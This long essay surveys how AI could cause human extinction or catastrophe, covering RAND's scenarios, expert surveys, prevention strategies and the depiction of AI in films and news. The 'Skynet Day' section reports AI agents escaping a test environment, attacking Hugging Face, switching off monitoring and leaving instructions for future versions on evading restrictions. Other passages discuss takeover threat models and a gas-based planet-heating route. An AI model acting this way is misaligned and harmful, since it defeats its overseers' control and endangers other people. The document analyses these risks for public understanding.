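The third scenario was deliberate heating of the planet. Vermeer argues that ordinary climate change would not cause extinction because people could move, to the poles if necessary. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred million tonnes of them, less than the weight of plastic the world makes each year, could make the whole Earth uninhabitable.

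Sulphur hexafluoride, a gas used in high-voltage switches, traps about 24,000 times as much heat over a century as the same weight of carbon dioxide. So 300 million tonnes of it would match almost 200 years of the world's carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels at the present rate.

Making that much in secret would be extremely difficult. The world now emits roughly 9,000 tonnes of sulphur hexafluoride a year. If 0.1% of a 300-million-tonne stockpile leaked during production, 300,000 tonnes would reach the air. Scientists have noticed much smaller releases. In 2018 they reported that emissions of CFC-11, a banned gas that damages the ozone layer, had unexpectedly risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China.

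RAND's researchers called this route a true extinction threat that could refute their hypothesis. They also said it was unclear what AI would contribute. A government could in principle build the factories without AI, and an AI would have to get them built without anyone questioning the purpose of the gas.

From the three scenarios they derived four things an AI would need in order to cause extinction:

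1. the objective of causing it;
2. control over key physical systems, such as missile launchers or chemical plants;
3. the ability to persuade people to help and to hide what it was doing;
4. the ability to keep running without human maintenance.

The fourth is furthest from present technology, because robots cannot yet maintain power stations or make chips. Vermeer still thinks someone could plausibly create an AI with all four, perhaps unintentionally.

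The first requirement is the most doubtful. It fits the three scenarios, which all need a long, deliberate effort. But people have driven many species extinct without meaning to, often by taking over their habitat. An AI-run economy that outbid people for land and energy, as in the worst version of gradual displacement, could do the same to us. RAND's researchers did not study that route.

The study's hypothesis was also easy to defend, because almost no scenario about a technology that doesn't yet exist could be conclusive. The failure to find one is therefore weak evidence of safety. The study is valuable mainly for showing how hard it is to reach the last survivors and which physical steps an attacker could not skip.

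### An AI with unlimited time

The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit group, replied that RAND had studied the wrong problem. Conquerors seldom kill everyone in the territory they want. In May 1940 German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, and the Netherlands, with 9 million inhabitants, surrendered. By the group's calculation, Germany gained control by killing about 0.01% of the population. An AI that had gained control of the world could cause extinction by any method, over any length of time.

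A strong objection to reading RAND's study as reassurance about AI in general is that most of the obstacles it identifies come from resistance, and an AI in control would face much less of it. Such an AI could build chemical plants openly and spend decades replacing its human maintainers with robots, and it would not need to reach every remote island in the first year.

The Rotterdam example is less convincing, because an AI would need to win control and then keep it. German troops had already overrun much of the country, so the bombing was only the last part of a military defeat. The occupiers then depended on Dutch officials, police and railway workers, and Allied armies ended the occupation after five years.

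The claim that an AI would have unlimited time assumes that its control would be permanent. If an AI had a 1% chance of losing control each year, it would have about a 37% chance of keeping control for a century. It might need much less than a century, or it might become harder to remove as it built more robots, but assuming permanent control doesn't show that either is true.

RAND asked how an AI could kill everyone while people were still able to fight back, whereas the Observatory asked what could happen once they no longer could. Most researchers would call a permanent loss of control an existential catastrophe in itself.

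### What 272 experts expect

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, compared a much wider range of dangers. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The study involved 272 experts from 37 countries, of whom 214 completed all three rounds between September and November 2025.

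The experts considered 24 risks, from loss of privacy to AI-assisted weapons, and rated the severity of only those they knew about. For each one they rated, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the next five years. They did this twice, first assuming that companies and governments would take no further measures against AI risks, then assuming that they would take practical, cost-effective ones. These are the average estimates for the five risks they judged most severe.

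| Risk | Chance of catastrophe without new measures | With practical measures |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% | Between 5% and 10% |

Without new measures, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, compared with five if new measures were taken. Three of those five are in the table, and the other two are environmental harm (12%) and inequality and unemployment (11%).

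These percentages include outcomes with fewer than a million deaths, because an outcome also counted as catastrophic if it cost more than $100 billion or did comparable damage to something less tangible, such as democracy or privacy. Hurricane Katrina, which killed fewer than 2,000 people and caused about $125 billion of damage in 2005, would have passed the financial threshold, as would the cyberattack in Lloyd's blackout scenario.

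Treating $100 billion and a million deaths as equally severe implies a value of $100,000 per life. The threshold ÓhÉigeartaigh cites, 10 million lives or $10 trillion, implies $1 million per life. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their kinds of harm may not be equivalent. They raised the financial threshold from $10 billion after a pilot because some AI-related risks already cost more than that every year.

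On average, the experts gave each of the 24 risks at least a 5% chance of catastrophe, even with practical measures. The format probably explains part of this result. People who have to spread 100 points over five boxes may put a few in the last one without much thought, and a few people who put in many can raise the average. The experts were also AI risk specialists, who may be more worried than others in their field. Forecasting tournaments cited in the study produced estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030, although their threshold for catastrophe was 800 million deaths.

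The figures cannot simply be combined either. If 18 risks each had an independent 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 85%. Saeri and colleagues warn against combining their results this way, because they did not ask for a joint estimate and the risks are likely to be correlated. Some risks also overlap, since an AI that helped someone make a bioweapon could count under both of the top two headings.

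The study's main drawback for comparing physical routes is that its "weapons and cyberattacks" category combines pathogens, hacking and autonomous weapons. The results show that experts worry about deliberate attacks at least as much as about any other AI risk, but not which attack they expect. The order of the top five risks also means little, since their average severity scores ranged only from 3.44 to 3.49 out of 5.

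An older survey distinguished the routes more clearly. Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett published it in 2021, before ChatGPT. They asked 135 researchers in AI safety and governance to assume that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and to say how it had probably happened. Seventy-five replied. The choices were a takeover by one superintelligent system, a takeover by many power-seeking systems, a gradual decline in which AI pursued the wrong measures of success, a war made worse by AI, deliberate misuse, and "other scenarios".

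The median probability for each of the five named scenarios was between 10% and 12.5%, but the researchers disagreed strongly. For every scenario, at least one gave a probability of 70% or more, while 77% gave at least one scenario 5% or less. Most were not confident in their answers, and the median confidence was 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

The researchers had to assume a catastrophe, so their answers do not indicate how likely one is. The Delphi study does estimate likelihood, but for broader categories and milder disasters. In both surveys, experts did not single out any route as clearly the most likely.

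"Other scenarios" had the highest median in the 2021 survey, at 20%. This catch-all category covered many possibilities, but some respondents described specific scenarios, most of which had never appeared in print.

### The route nobody has named

Some writers argue that lists of routes miss the point, because an AI much cleverer than people would find a route nobody had thought of. In Prothom Alo's *Doomsday tech*, Stuart Russell compares this to asking chimpanzees how humans could wipe them out. He says they probably couldn't give all the right answers.

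Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar case in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Adler's review of the same title explains their distinction between "hard calls" and "easy calls". Anyone can predict that an ice cube will melt, or that the chess program Stockfish will beat almost anyone, even though nobody can predict the path of each molecule or each move. They think a superintelligence's victory is likewise an easy call, though the method it would use is a hard one.

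The argument needs four premises:

1. Someone builds an AI that is far better than people at achieving goals in the physical world.
2. Its goals conflict with human survival or control.
3. There are workable routes to defeating humanity that people haven't thought of.
4. The AI can find one of them and complete it before people can stop it.

The chess comparison supports the first premise only in part. Stockfish plays with fixed rules, a full view of the board and equal forces. A grandmaster who started with an extra queen would probably beat it in a slow game, because skill can make up for only so much missing material. Humanity would start with the armies, factories and power stations. An AI might acquire some of these first, for example by earning money or persuading people to hand over control, but then its route would begin with steps people have already named.

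Experts are divided on the second premise. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey of 111 people with experience or advanced training in AI, only about one in ten of those invited. Of the respondents, 51% agreed that advanced systems will spontaneously develop drives for self-preservation and control, while 37% agreed that future AI will consist of tools without goals of their own. The least worried respondents knew the least about AI safety research, but this doesn't prove them wrong, since people who find the arguments convincing are more likely to read further.

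History supports the third premise. In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed getting power from atoms as "moonshine", and 12 years later atomic bombs destroyed two cities. Hardly any expert in the early 1930s would have included an atomic bomb in a list of ways to destroy a city. A list of routes made today probably has gaps too.

The bomb also illustrates the difficulty with the fourth premise. After scientists had understood the principle, the United States still needed about three years, enormous factories and more than 100,000 workers to build one. A cleverer designer might have needed fewer experiments, but would still have needed uranium. *Resources for Chapter 6*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, lists the time an AI would need among the objections the book answers. It remains the weakest point in the argument, because intelligence can speed up design much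 more easily than construction.

Much of the wider dispute is about this last step. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to break down the arguments of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast. In one comparison, the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy agreed about the present state of the technology and how bad extinction would be, but disagreed about how fast AI would improve and whether people could recover from a failure. LeCun expects countermeasures to keep pace with threats, as they have in the past, while Yampolskiy thinks there would be no second chance.

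Critics often complain that the argument is impossible to refute. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) object that Yudkowsky and Soares's book contains less evidence than its title would lead readers to expect. The three run Mechanize, a company that develops AI to automate work, so they have a commercial interest, but they have a point. If any one route fails, defenders can say that the AI would use another, as in the dispute over diamondoid bacteria.

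Once someone names a route, others can test it. Russell suggests that a future AI might remove the oxygen from the atmosphere. But burning every living thing on Earth would use up only about 0.1% of that oxygen, so the AI would need some other process on a colossal scale. Predictions that give a date can also fail. Shariatmadari (2025) recalls in *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review* that Yudkowsky once claimed nanotechnology would destroy humanity "no later than 2010", but adds that a person can be overconfident and still be right.

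Researchers can also test the first two premises by checking whether AI systems resist being switched off or hide what they are doing, and how well they handle physical experiments. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), the 2026 International AI Safety Report found that current systems could not cause humanity to lose control. They would have to get much better at planning over long periods, evading oversight and resisting shutdown. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, after that report came out, which makes its finding less reassuring but doesn't overturn it.

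Critics can therefore fairly call the conclusion unfalsifiable, but some of its premises can be tested. People can reasonably expect every list to miss some dangerous routes, and set aside some probability for them. Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* does this with a single estimate that covers all means. To be certain of the outcome, people would need strong evidence for all four premises, and there is very little for the fourth.

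### Prevention by route and at the source

Some safeguards block one route to harm, whoever is behind it. Examples include DNA screening, better security for power grids, and radar checks on missile warnings. Another RAND report, which Axios mentions, lists nine measures to stop people from using AI to make bioweapons. Other safeguards try to keep the AI itself from causing or assisting harm by any route.

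In the invented example, six routes share their first two steps, and every step has a 50% chance of success. The chance that at least one route succeeds is about 14%. Blocking one route completely lowers this to about 12%, while halving the chance of the first shared step lowers it to about 7%. A capable AI might also respond to a blocked route by putting more effort into the others, which would make blocking one route even less effective.

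Saeri and colleagues make the same point about real safeguards. One model can help with cyberattacks, disinformation and weapons, so measures such as filtering its answers or protecting it from theft can reduce many risks at once. They also note that no technical safeguard on a model solves problems caused by the structure of the market, such as wealth and power gathering in a few companies. A perfectly obedient AI could make a coup easier, so preventing one at the source depends on who gives the AI its orders.

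The most drastic way to prevent catastrophe at the source is to stop anyone from building a superintelligence until it is safe to do so. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a treaty to do this. It describes the companies in the race as stuck in a collective action problem, because each may fear the result, but one that stops alone mostly helps its rivals. Vermeer opposes shutting down AI development because people value its benefits and the danger of extinction is highly uncertain. He prefers safety research, fewer nuclear weapons, limits on powerful greenhouse gases and better pandemic surveillance.

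Most of Vermeer's measures are prevention by route. Unlike a treaty, they can be started by one country alone, and they would be useful even if AI never became dangerous. Pandemic surveillance also detects natural diseases, and a utility that can restore power by hand is better prepared for storms. These measures would also remain in place if control of the AI failed.

They work only if someone knows the route in advance. In *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, Critch and Tsimerman (2025) describe ways that AI could lead to the death of all or almost all humans, hoping to win public support for prevention. Each route that they or others identify gives governments something specific to guard. Only control of the AI and general preparations, such as food reserves and backup communications, would help against routes that nobody identifies. How much to spend on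 controlling the AI therefore depends heavily on the first two premises of the unnamed-route argument, while the case for DNA screening doesn't depend on them.

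## What films, news pictures and headlines show

The usual picture of an AI catastrophe shows a metal figure with glowing eyes, not a missile or a virus. That picture comes from a story much older than computers, in which an artificial servant turns on the people who made it.

### The rebelling machine

The earliest artificial servants were obedient. The University of Cambridge's *From Homer to HAL* describes how, in Homer's *Iliad*, the god Hephaestus makes women of gold to help him around his forge. The Royal Society's *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter*, based on four workshops in 2017 and 2018, treats Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818) as the model for later stories of rebellion, although the monster is a living creature, not a machine.

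Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920) introduced the word "robot". In the play, a factory makes artificial people and sells them as cheap workers. The robots revolt and kill every human except one builder, who still works with his hands. But the formula for making robots has been burned, so they face extinction too. The AI in RAND's study that kills the people who maintain it is in a similar position.

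Later writers kept the rebellion but changed the machine, its reasons and its weapons.

| Work | Form of the AI | Why it acts | How it does harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| *R.U.R.* (1920) | Artificial people | Resentment of their masters | Armed revolt |
| *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968) | A voice and a camera lens | To protect its mission | Control of a spacecraft |
| *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970) | A computer inside a mountain | To prevent war by ruling | Nuclear missiles |
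| *WarGames* (1983) | A military computer | To win what it treats as a game | Nuclear missiles |
| *The Terminator* (1984) | A military network, later with robots | Self-preservation | Nuclear war, then robots |
| *Resident Evil* (2002) | A laboratory's computer | To contain a virus | Sealed rooms and gas |
| *Eagle Eye* (2008) | A Pentagon computer | To remove leaders it judges dangerous | Threats by phone, hacked machinery |

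These well-known examples are not a representative sample, but only the first plot depends entirely on human-shaped bodies, and three of the seven rely on nuclear weapons. Recent films still feature both robots and AIs without bodies as enemies. In *M3GAN* (2022), a robot doll kills people who seem to threaten the child in its care. In *Mission: Impossible – The Final Reckoning* (2025), an AI takes over one country's nuclear arsenal after another.

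### What larger samples contain

*Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* (Cave and Dihal, 2019) surveys 300 works of fiction and non-fiction and sorts the findings into four hopes, each with a matching fear.

| Hope | Fear |
|---|---|
| A much longer life | Losing one's identity |
| A life without work | Becoming redundant |
| AI that satisfies every desire | People no longer needing each other |
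| Power over others | AI turning against us |

Only the last of these fears is about machines rebelling. The fear of becoming redundant is close to gradual displacement. The hope of power over others is itself a danger to everyone else if the person who has it is planning a coup.

Cave and Dihal argue that control connects each hope about AI to its corresponding fear. The Royal Society similarly reports that control, or the loss of it, was a recurring theme of films about AI in a collection of more than 100,000 film subtitles.

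*Visions of Artificial Intelligence and Robots in Science Fiction* (Osawa, Miyamoto and colleagues, 2022) examines 115 fictional AI characters and systems, chosen with help from experts from Japan's association of science fiction writers. The researchers scored each one on features such as human shape, consciousness, language and connection to a network, then used a statistical method to group those with similar scores.

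| Group | Number | Typical example |
|---|---|---|
| Human type | 46 (40%) | The robots of Isaac Asimov's *I, Robot* |
| "Buddy", usually a vehicle or tool that works with people | 26 (23%) | HAL 9000 in *2001* |
| Infrastructure | 25 (22%) | Skynet in *The Terminator* |
| Simple machine | 18 (16%) | Automatic devices that cannot adapt |

The human type was the largest group, but it does not include HAL and Skynet, two of the most famous villains in cinema. The most common job for AIs of the human type was housework. Infrastructure AI is a more recent idea, and none of its examples dates from before 1970.

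The 40% figure is a poor measure of what audiences see. Only seven of the 115 came from films, while 93 were from novels. The experts also aimed for variety and chose the original where several works had a similar AI, so many films with the same killer robot would have counted only once.

### Why the enemy has a body and a motive

The Royal Society gives three reasons why storytellers make AI look human. People regard themselves as the most intelligent animals, so they picture other intelligent beings, including gods and angels, in their own shape. They also imagine machines doing jobs that people do. The third applies particularly to film and television, where "visual storytelling" needs bodies. A human actor can play a robot, and viewers can read the robot's feelings in the actor's face.

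Novelists have more freedom than film-makers, who have to put something on the screen. In E. M. Forster's story *The Machine Stops*, humanity depends on and worships a vast system with no body. Iain M. Banks's *Culture* novels describe a society governed by benevolent distributed AI systems.

A robot body also gives the hero something to fight. Audiences can follow a chase or a gun battle without understanding computers, and when the robot falls they know the danger is over. In *2001*, HAL has no humanoid body, but it has a calm voice and a red lens, and the surviving astronaut disconnects it by hand, piece by piece.

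*Untold AI* (2018), a series of articles by the designer Christopher Noessel, examines about 120 films and television series. Noessel complains that AI villains are often evil for no reason or want something very human, such as revenge. Such villains are quicker to explain than a machine that harms people while faithfully pursuing a badly chosen goal.

Noessel blames both audiences and producers. Viewers who know little about AI accept implausible plots, and producers approve the scripts they expect viewers to accept. Many of those viewers then learn about AI from the films.

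### Routes on and off the screen

Films show several of the physical routes to catastrophe, though seldom accurately. Nuclear war is the best covered. In *Eagle Eye*, a computer hacks phones, traffic lights and cranes to force strangers to carry out parts of a plot they don't understand. The AI in *Ex Machina* (2014) persuades a programmer to help it escape. In *Leave the World Behind* (2023), communications fail and self-driving cars crash into each other, but the attackers appear to be people.

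Epidemics and AI are both common in films, but films rarely combine them in the way biosecurity researchers fear. In *Resident Evil*, a thief releases the virus, and the computer kills the laboratory's staff to stop it spreading. A film about the route researchers fear would have to show a person with ordinary skills asking a chatbot for help over many months, mostly in a room full of laboratory equipment.

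*Transcendence* (2014) includes tiny self-replicating machines. In *RoboCop* (1987), the police robot enforces the law, but a hidden rule stops it from arresting executives of the company that made it. This is a small-scale version of the secret loyalty that researchers now worry about in AI-enabled coups.

Films almost never show gradual displacement without a villain. *WALL·E* (2008) comes closest. Its passengers have let machines do everything for so long that they can hardly walk, but the ship's autopilot eventually fights the captain for control, and the captain wins by standing up and switching it off. Researchers worry about a version with no such switch and nobody to fight.

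Two other routes seem to be missing altogether: the deliberate release of powerful greenhouse gases, and a nuclear crisis in which tired officials follow an AI's confident but mistaken assessment.

Noessel more systematically compared the films with experts' manifestos and books about AI, checking which of the experts' recommendations a viewer might learn from the films. The films contained 22, including banning autonomous weapons and preventing any one group from monopolising AI. Another 27 were absent, according to *Untold AI*, including keeping AI secure from people who would abuse it, managing the effects on jobs, settling who is legally liable for harm, and finding measurements that would warn of dangerous trends. He also found 12 lessons in the films that matched no concern of AI professionals.

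One person judged what each film teaches, and the survey predates ChatGPT. It also includes five Terminator films, which gives that story extra weight. But the omissions make sense. Noessel points out that films reduce building and testing to a montage because the work is slow and repetitive. A monitoring system is even harder to show on film, because the writer must explain both the AI and the system that monitors it.

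For *Expert views about missing AI narratives* (2022), Chubb, Reed and Cowling asked scholars which stories about AI nobody was telling. The scholars thought the dominant stories focused on either threats or easy technical solutions and left out the everyday realities of the technology.

### Pictures in the news

Like film-makers, news editors have trouble depicting a language model because it has no appearance. In a conversation published by AIhub (2022), one researcher said robotics was easier to illustrate because a photographer could show a robot doing something. She had searched hard for photographs of people using the technology, but the ones she found showed either the machine or its application, and rarely showed both with a person.

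Stock photography is a quick way to illustrate articles about AI. AI Snake Oil's *Generative AI models generate AI hype* lists the usual images: humanoid robots, floating letters and numbers on a blue background, and a robot shaking a human hand. Most of the articles they accompany are about finding patterns in data. In the Reuters Institute's *What's wrong with the robots?*, the Oxford researcher Maggie Mustaklem argues that it is time to stop using such images. She has compared using them to putting a photograph of a pear on an article about apples.

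Counts of published pictures only partly support the complaint. In *The thousand faces of images in AI news*, Zhai, Guo and colleagues (2025) used software to group pictures from an online collection of AI news. Robots were the most common type, and their share grew between 2015 and 2019.

The pictures in German newspapers and magazines were quite different. In 2019 and in the year after ChatGPT's release, six leading titles published 818 pictures with articles about AI. The table shows each type of object as a share of all the objects researchers identified in those pictures.

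| Object | 2019 | November 2022 to October 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| People | 44% | 45% |
| Robots | 16% | 7% |
| Computers and their parts | 9% | 13% |

Most of the people pictured were scientists, managers, artists or others whom the article discussed. When a robot appeared in the later period, it was almost always humanoid (97%). But only 8% of the articles on generative AI, which writes text or makes images, carried a picture of one. Editors could now show ChatGPT's screen instead.

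The two sets of results don't necessarily conflict. Zhai and colleagues studied earlier pictures from a different collection. Serious German newspapers also employ picture editors and often send photographers to interviews, whereas websites that need an illustration within minutes may still use the robot. The German counts are good evidence that the cliché is avoidable, but they don't show that it has disappeared everywhere.

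### "Skynet Day"

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face without being instructed to. The Associated Press reported a new name for 22 July, "Skynet Day", after the military network in *The Terminator*.

The date marks the reaction to the news. LB.ua's *Програма від OpenAI вирвалася з-під контролю* (2026) relays a Reuters timeline in which the agents first tried to leave the test environment on 9 July and the attack took place from 11 to 13 July. OpenAI's staff found traces of the attack in their logs on the weekend of 18 and 19 July, after Hugging Face had contacted the FBI, and OpenAI admitted its part on 21 July.

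Some of the first headlines read like film plots, such as the Daily Beast's *Rogue AI Escapes Human Control Just Like We Feared*. The article mentioned, but the headline did not, that for the test OpenAI had reduced the model's usual refusal to help with hacking. The Week's *Rogue AI* (2026) had a description saying the technology "has a mind of its own", although the picture was only OpenAI's logo.

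AP's reporters, Laurie Kellman and Lindsey Bahr, were more careful. Their full story, as published by WTOP, a Washington radio station, says that the Skynet of the films is not at hand. ABC News' headline, *For some, so-called 'Skynet Day' came too close to sci-fi* (2026), left out that statement but qualified the name with "so-called". Six days after ABC's version, The Vindicator, an Ohio newspaper, ran the story as business news and dropped that qualifier too, shortening the headline to *‘Skynet Day’* (2026).

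The comparison with Skynet was right in several ways. The system acted through computer networks, as Skynet does at first, without a robot. It went beyond what its makers had asked for, and they failed to contain it. According to LB.ua, Reuters' sources also said that the system had earlier switched off monitoring and left instructions for future versions on how to get around its restrictions. If the sources are right, those actions resemble Skynet's resistance to control more closely than the break-in does.

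But Skynet tries to destroy humanity, while OpenAI's agents were taking a hacking test. They didn't need to be conscious or hate anyone to do what they did, and the incident involved no weapons or deaths. OpenAI also took about a week to find out that its own system was the attacker, which may be the most worrying part. The film misses this, because Skynet's operators realise what is happening and try to shut it down.

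People had already used the same label for very different machines. AP mentions a Reddit user who said Skynet had arrived and was called Lavender, an Israeli system that scores people from 0 to 100 on how likely they are to be militants. The Israeli military says that analysts examine each target independently. If they do this too hastily, the danger comes from people trusting a machine's recommendation. Skynet is a poor guide to that danger because it disobeys its operators.

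### The dispute over *The Terminator*

Many people who warn about AI dislike comparisons to the *Terminator* films as much as people who think the warnings are foolish do. In a 2021 podcast, Matthew Yglesias asked Kelsey Piper, a journalist who covers AI risk, whether the danger in *Terminator 2* was real. Piper said that AI risk didn't look much like the film, and that stories about robots that loathe humanity had damaged work on the subject by making it sound ridiculous.

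A writer on the Effective Altruism Forum who uses the name skluug thinks she should have said yes. Apart from the time travel, the film rests on two claims that serious researchers also make: people may build AI more powerful than themselves, and it may not share their goals. In skluug's view, listeners already understand the idea, and telling them they have it wrong makes them feel stupid and uncertain.

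Much of the argument is about Skynet's motive. The podcast host Sam Harris described the "Terminator scenario" as one in which AI becomes spontaneously malicious, and called that a cartoon fear. But skluug quotes the films to show that Skynet doesn't hate anyone. It sees all people as a threat, and in the second film it attacks when its operators try to shut it down. The attack illustrates instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would have reason to take some of the same steps, such as preventing anyone from switching them off. skluug suspects that critics are remembering *The Matrix* (1999), in which an agent of the machines compares humanity to a plague.

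Skluug is right about the motive the script gives Skynet, but the critics have the better case about robot bodies. Skynet first fires nuclear missiles at Russia to provoke a counterattack, which kills three billion people, and sends robots only later. Reason's *The Terminator*, a short review, describes the same order of events. But the films spend most of their time on the robots, and a still of a nuclear control room would be much less recognisable as an advertisement for them.

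The films also mislead people about consciousness. *Terminator 2* gives the exact minute when Skynet becomes self-aware, as if the danger began then. An AI system could copy itself, deceive its operators or break into a network without anyone knowing whether it was conscious. People who wait for a machine to become conscious may therefore ignore the relevant evidence in its behavior.

Yisong Yue, a computer scientist at Caltech, objects to the films' physical details. In *Apocalypse Delayed*, a chapter in a 2026 textbook, Curtin quotes him as saying that AI could do a lot of harm, but in a manner that "will not be anything like what's in these movies". Curtin argues that *Terminator 2* makes it harder for experts to give a more grounded account. skluug accepts that the films underplay superior intelligence, since humans and machines fight on fairly equal terms, but concludes that the real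 danger would therefore be worse than *The Terminator*, and that saying it is "not like" the film gives false comfort.

Whichever of them is right, the comparison covers only one source of catastrophe, loss of control. It leaves out a terrorist with a chatbot, a president with an obedient robot army, and an economy that no longer needs workers. This omission is a larger problem than the time travel, because someone who accepts skluug's answer could still conclude that an AI is safe as long as it obeys.

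The image can also make every warning easier to dismiss. An essay from a16z, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, says AI is not killer software and robots that will "spring to life". Slashdot's *Is Concern About Deadly AI Overblown?* cites a 2023 Washington Post report that many researchers thought Skynet-like fears were not good science and distracted from problems such as privacy and copyright.

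The R Street Institute's *Terminators aren’t coming for us yet, so chill over AI* (2026), a September column by Steven Greenhut, uses the film in its title for the same purpose. But Greenhut then lists four ways an AI might cause doomsday, which he got from an AI agent: lethal pathogens, attacks on infrastructure, nuclear strikes, and manipulating people into destroying each other. None requires a humanoid robot, so the absence of Terminators is no reason to relax about them. In his stronger argument, which doesn't involve films, he doubts that legislators who struggle to modernise a state's motor vehicle department can impose meaningful controls on systems that even their makers don't fully understand.

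*Machine Learning in Contemporary Science Fiction* (2024) suggests that apocalyptic stories are worth keeping because, although they may undermine confidence in useful AI, they also give the public a way to examine a fear and decide whether it is plausible. This works best when people discuss the details of a film instead of only naming it. An accurate answer to whether AI risk is like *The Terminator* would be that the film's computer network resembles a real concern, but its robots mostly don't.

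### Better Images of AI

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, complained in 2023 that every article about the company in its early days had used "the same Terminator photo", Reason reports. Better Images of AI, a non-profit project, offers editors a library of pictures without the standard robots and glowing brains. It also offers them a guide, co-written in 2023 by Kanta Dihal, who worked on the survey of 300 works.

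The project argues that pictures of humanoid robots create unrealistic expectations of AI and hide the people responsible for it. To illustrate its interview with Mustaklem, the Reuters Institute used one of the alternatives, a collage by Anne Fehres and Luke Conroy called *Data is a Mirror of Us*. Its mirrors reflect a variety of human figures, as a reminder that AI systems learn from data that people produced.

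In the German figures, robots were already a minority of the objects pictured in 2019, which is a useful check on the project's diagnosis. The figures cannot show whether the project's remedy works. Robot pictures became less common after the project began, but ChatGPT arrived in the same period, and the researchers who counted the pictures think familiarity with such tools may explain the change. To test the remedy directly, researchers would have to give readers the same article with different pictures and compare what they then believed about AI.

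Abstract pictures have drawbacks too. Few readers would guess from a set of mirrors what an AI system does, and an editor may prefer an image that people recognise at once. AI Snake Oil objects to robot pictures partly because they obscure the fact that AI is a tool without agency. That is a fair description of software that finds patterns in data, but less so of agents that broke into another company without being told to. For that story, a diagram of the route from the test environment to Hugging Face's servers would have been more informative than either a robot or a mirror.

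## How images and stories change judgements of risk

Films and stock photographs of AI often show robots, but this alone doesn't show that they make people fear robots more than engineered pathogens or a gradual loss of power. Psychologists have identified several ways an image or story could distort someone's sense of danger, mostly through research on other subjects. Experiments on AI itself are fewer and newer, and they suggest that labels and phrasing matter less than critics of "killer robot" language assume, and that explicit warnings matter more.

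### Examples that come easily to mind

People often judge an event likely because examples of it come easily to mind, a habit psychologists call availability. In a 1978 study, Sarah Lichtenstein, Paul Slovic and colleagues showed Americans pairs of causes of death and asked which was more common. Strokes killed almost twice as many people as all accidents combined, but about 80% of participants chose accidents. Most also chose tornadoes over asthma, although asthma killed about 20 times as many people.

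News coverage may explain some of these mistakes. Barbara Combs and Slovic counted articles in two American newspapers and found about three times as many on homicide as on all diseases together, although disease killed roughly 100 times as many people. Participants tended to overestimate deaths from the causes that the newspapers covered heavily. This correlation doesn't show that the coverage caused the mistakes, because editors and readers may take an interest in the same kinds of death.

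People also use personal experience to judge risks. In 2005, Ralph Hertwig and colleagues found that participants' judgements about causes of death fitted well with how many cases they could recall among people they knew. Nobody knows a victim of an AI catastrophe, so people can't use personal experience to correct the impressions they get from films and news reports.

Robots seem to come to mind easily. *What Is Behind the Buzzword for Experts and Laymen* cites a survey in which Poles most often gave a humanoid robot, an advanced computer and a self-driving car as examples of AI. In other research, 90% of respondents knew that voice assistants use AI, but only one in three connected AI with shopping sites, video streaming and social media. People find it easier to think of AI they can see or talk to than AI that works out of sight.

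If availability affects judgements of AI catastrophes as it does judgements of tornadoes, people should overestimate the risk of those with a familiar image and underestimate the rest. Lichtenstein and colleagues could check their participants' answers against death records, but no such records exist for AI catastrophes. An experiment can therefore show that an image changed someone's estimate, but not whether it made the estimate less accurate.

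### Why detail convinces

In 1983 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman documented the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge a detailed story more likely than a bare one. At a conference in Istanbul in 1982, they had asked 115 professional forecasters to estimate the chances of various events in 1983. One group considered a complete break in diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union, and on average gave it 0.14%. Another group considered a Soviet invasion of Poland together with such a break, and on average gave it 0.47%. The combination can't be more likely than the break alone, because every future that contains both events also contains the break. But the invasion supplied a reason for the break, which made the forecast more believable.

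The same logic applies to a robot uprising. Compare two claims about the years up to 2050:

- Broad claim: an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and causes at least a million deaths.
- Uprising: a military AI system turns on its operators, takes over humanoid robots and kills at least a million people with them.

The uprising is one way for the broad claim to come true, so:

P(uprising) = P(broad claim) × P(military system | broad claim) × P(humanoid robots | broad claim and military system)

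Suppose there is a 2% chance that advanced AI causes a catastrophe. If a military system is responsible in 20% of such catastrophes, and humanoid robots do the killing in 5% of those, the chance of this kind of robot uprising is 0.02%, or 1 in 5,000. Someone who has just watched *The Terminator* might put the chance of the uprising alone at 3%, which would be inconsistent with a 2% chance of any AI catastrophe.

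The film can also lead people to underestimate the risk. Someone who finds killer robots silly may conclude that AI is safe, but the uprising is a small part of the danger. Deciding that it is impossible should lower the estimate for the broad claim only from 2% to 1.98%.

A detailed story can justify a higher estimate of risk if it reveals a route to catastrophe that people had overlooked. But naming routes raises estimates even when it adds no information. In an experiment that Tversky and Derek Koehler published in 1994, students put the chance that a death was due to natural causes at 58% on average. When other students estimated heart disease, cancer and "other natural causes" separately, the three figures added up to 73%. A survey that lists many AI dangers by name may therefore produce a higher total than one that asks about AI catastrophe as a whole.

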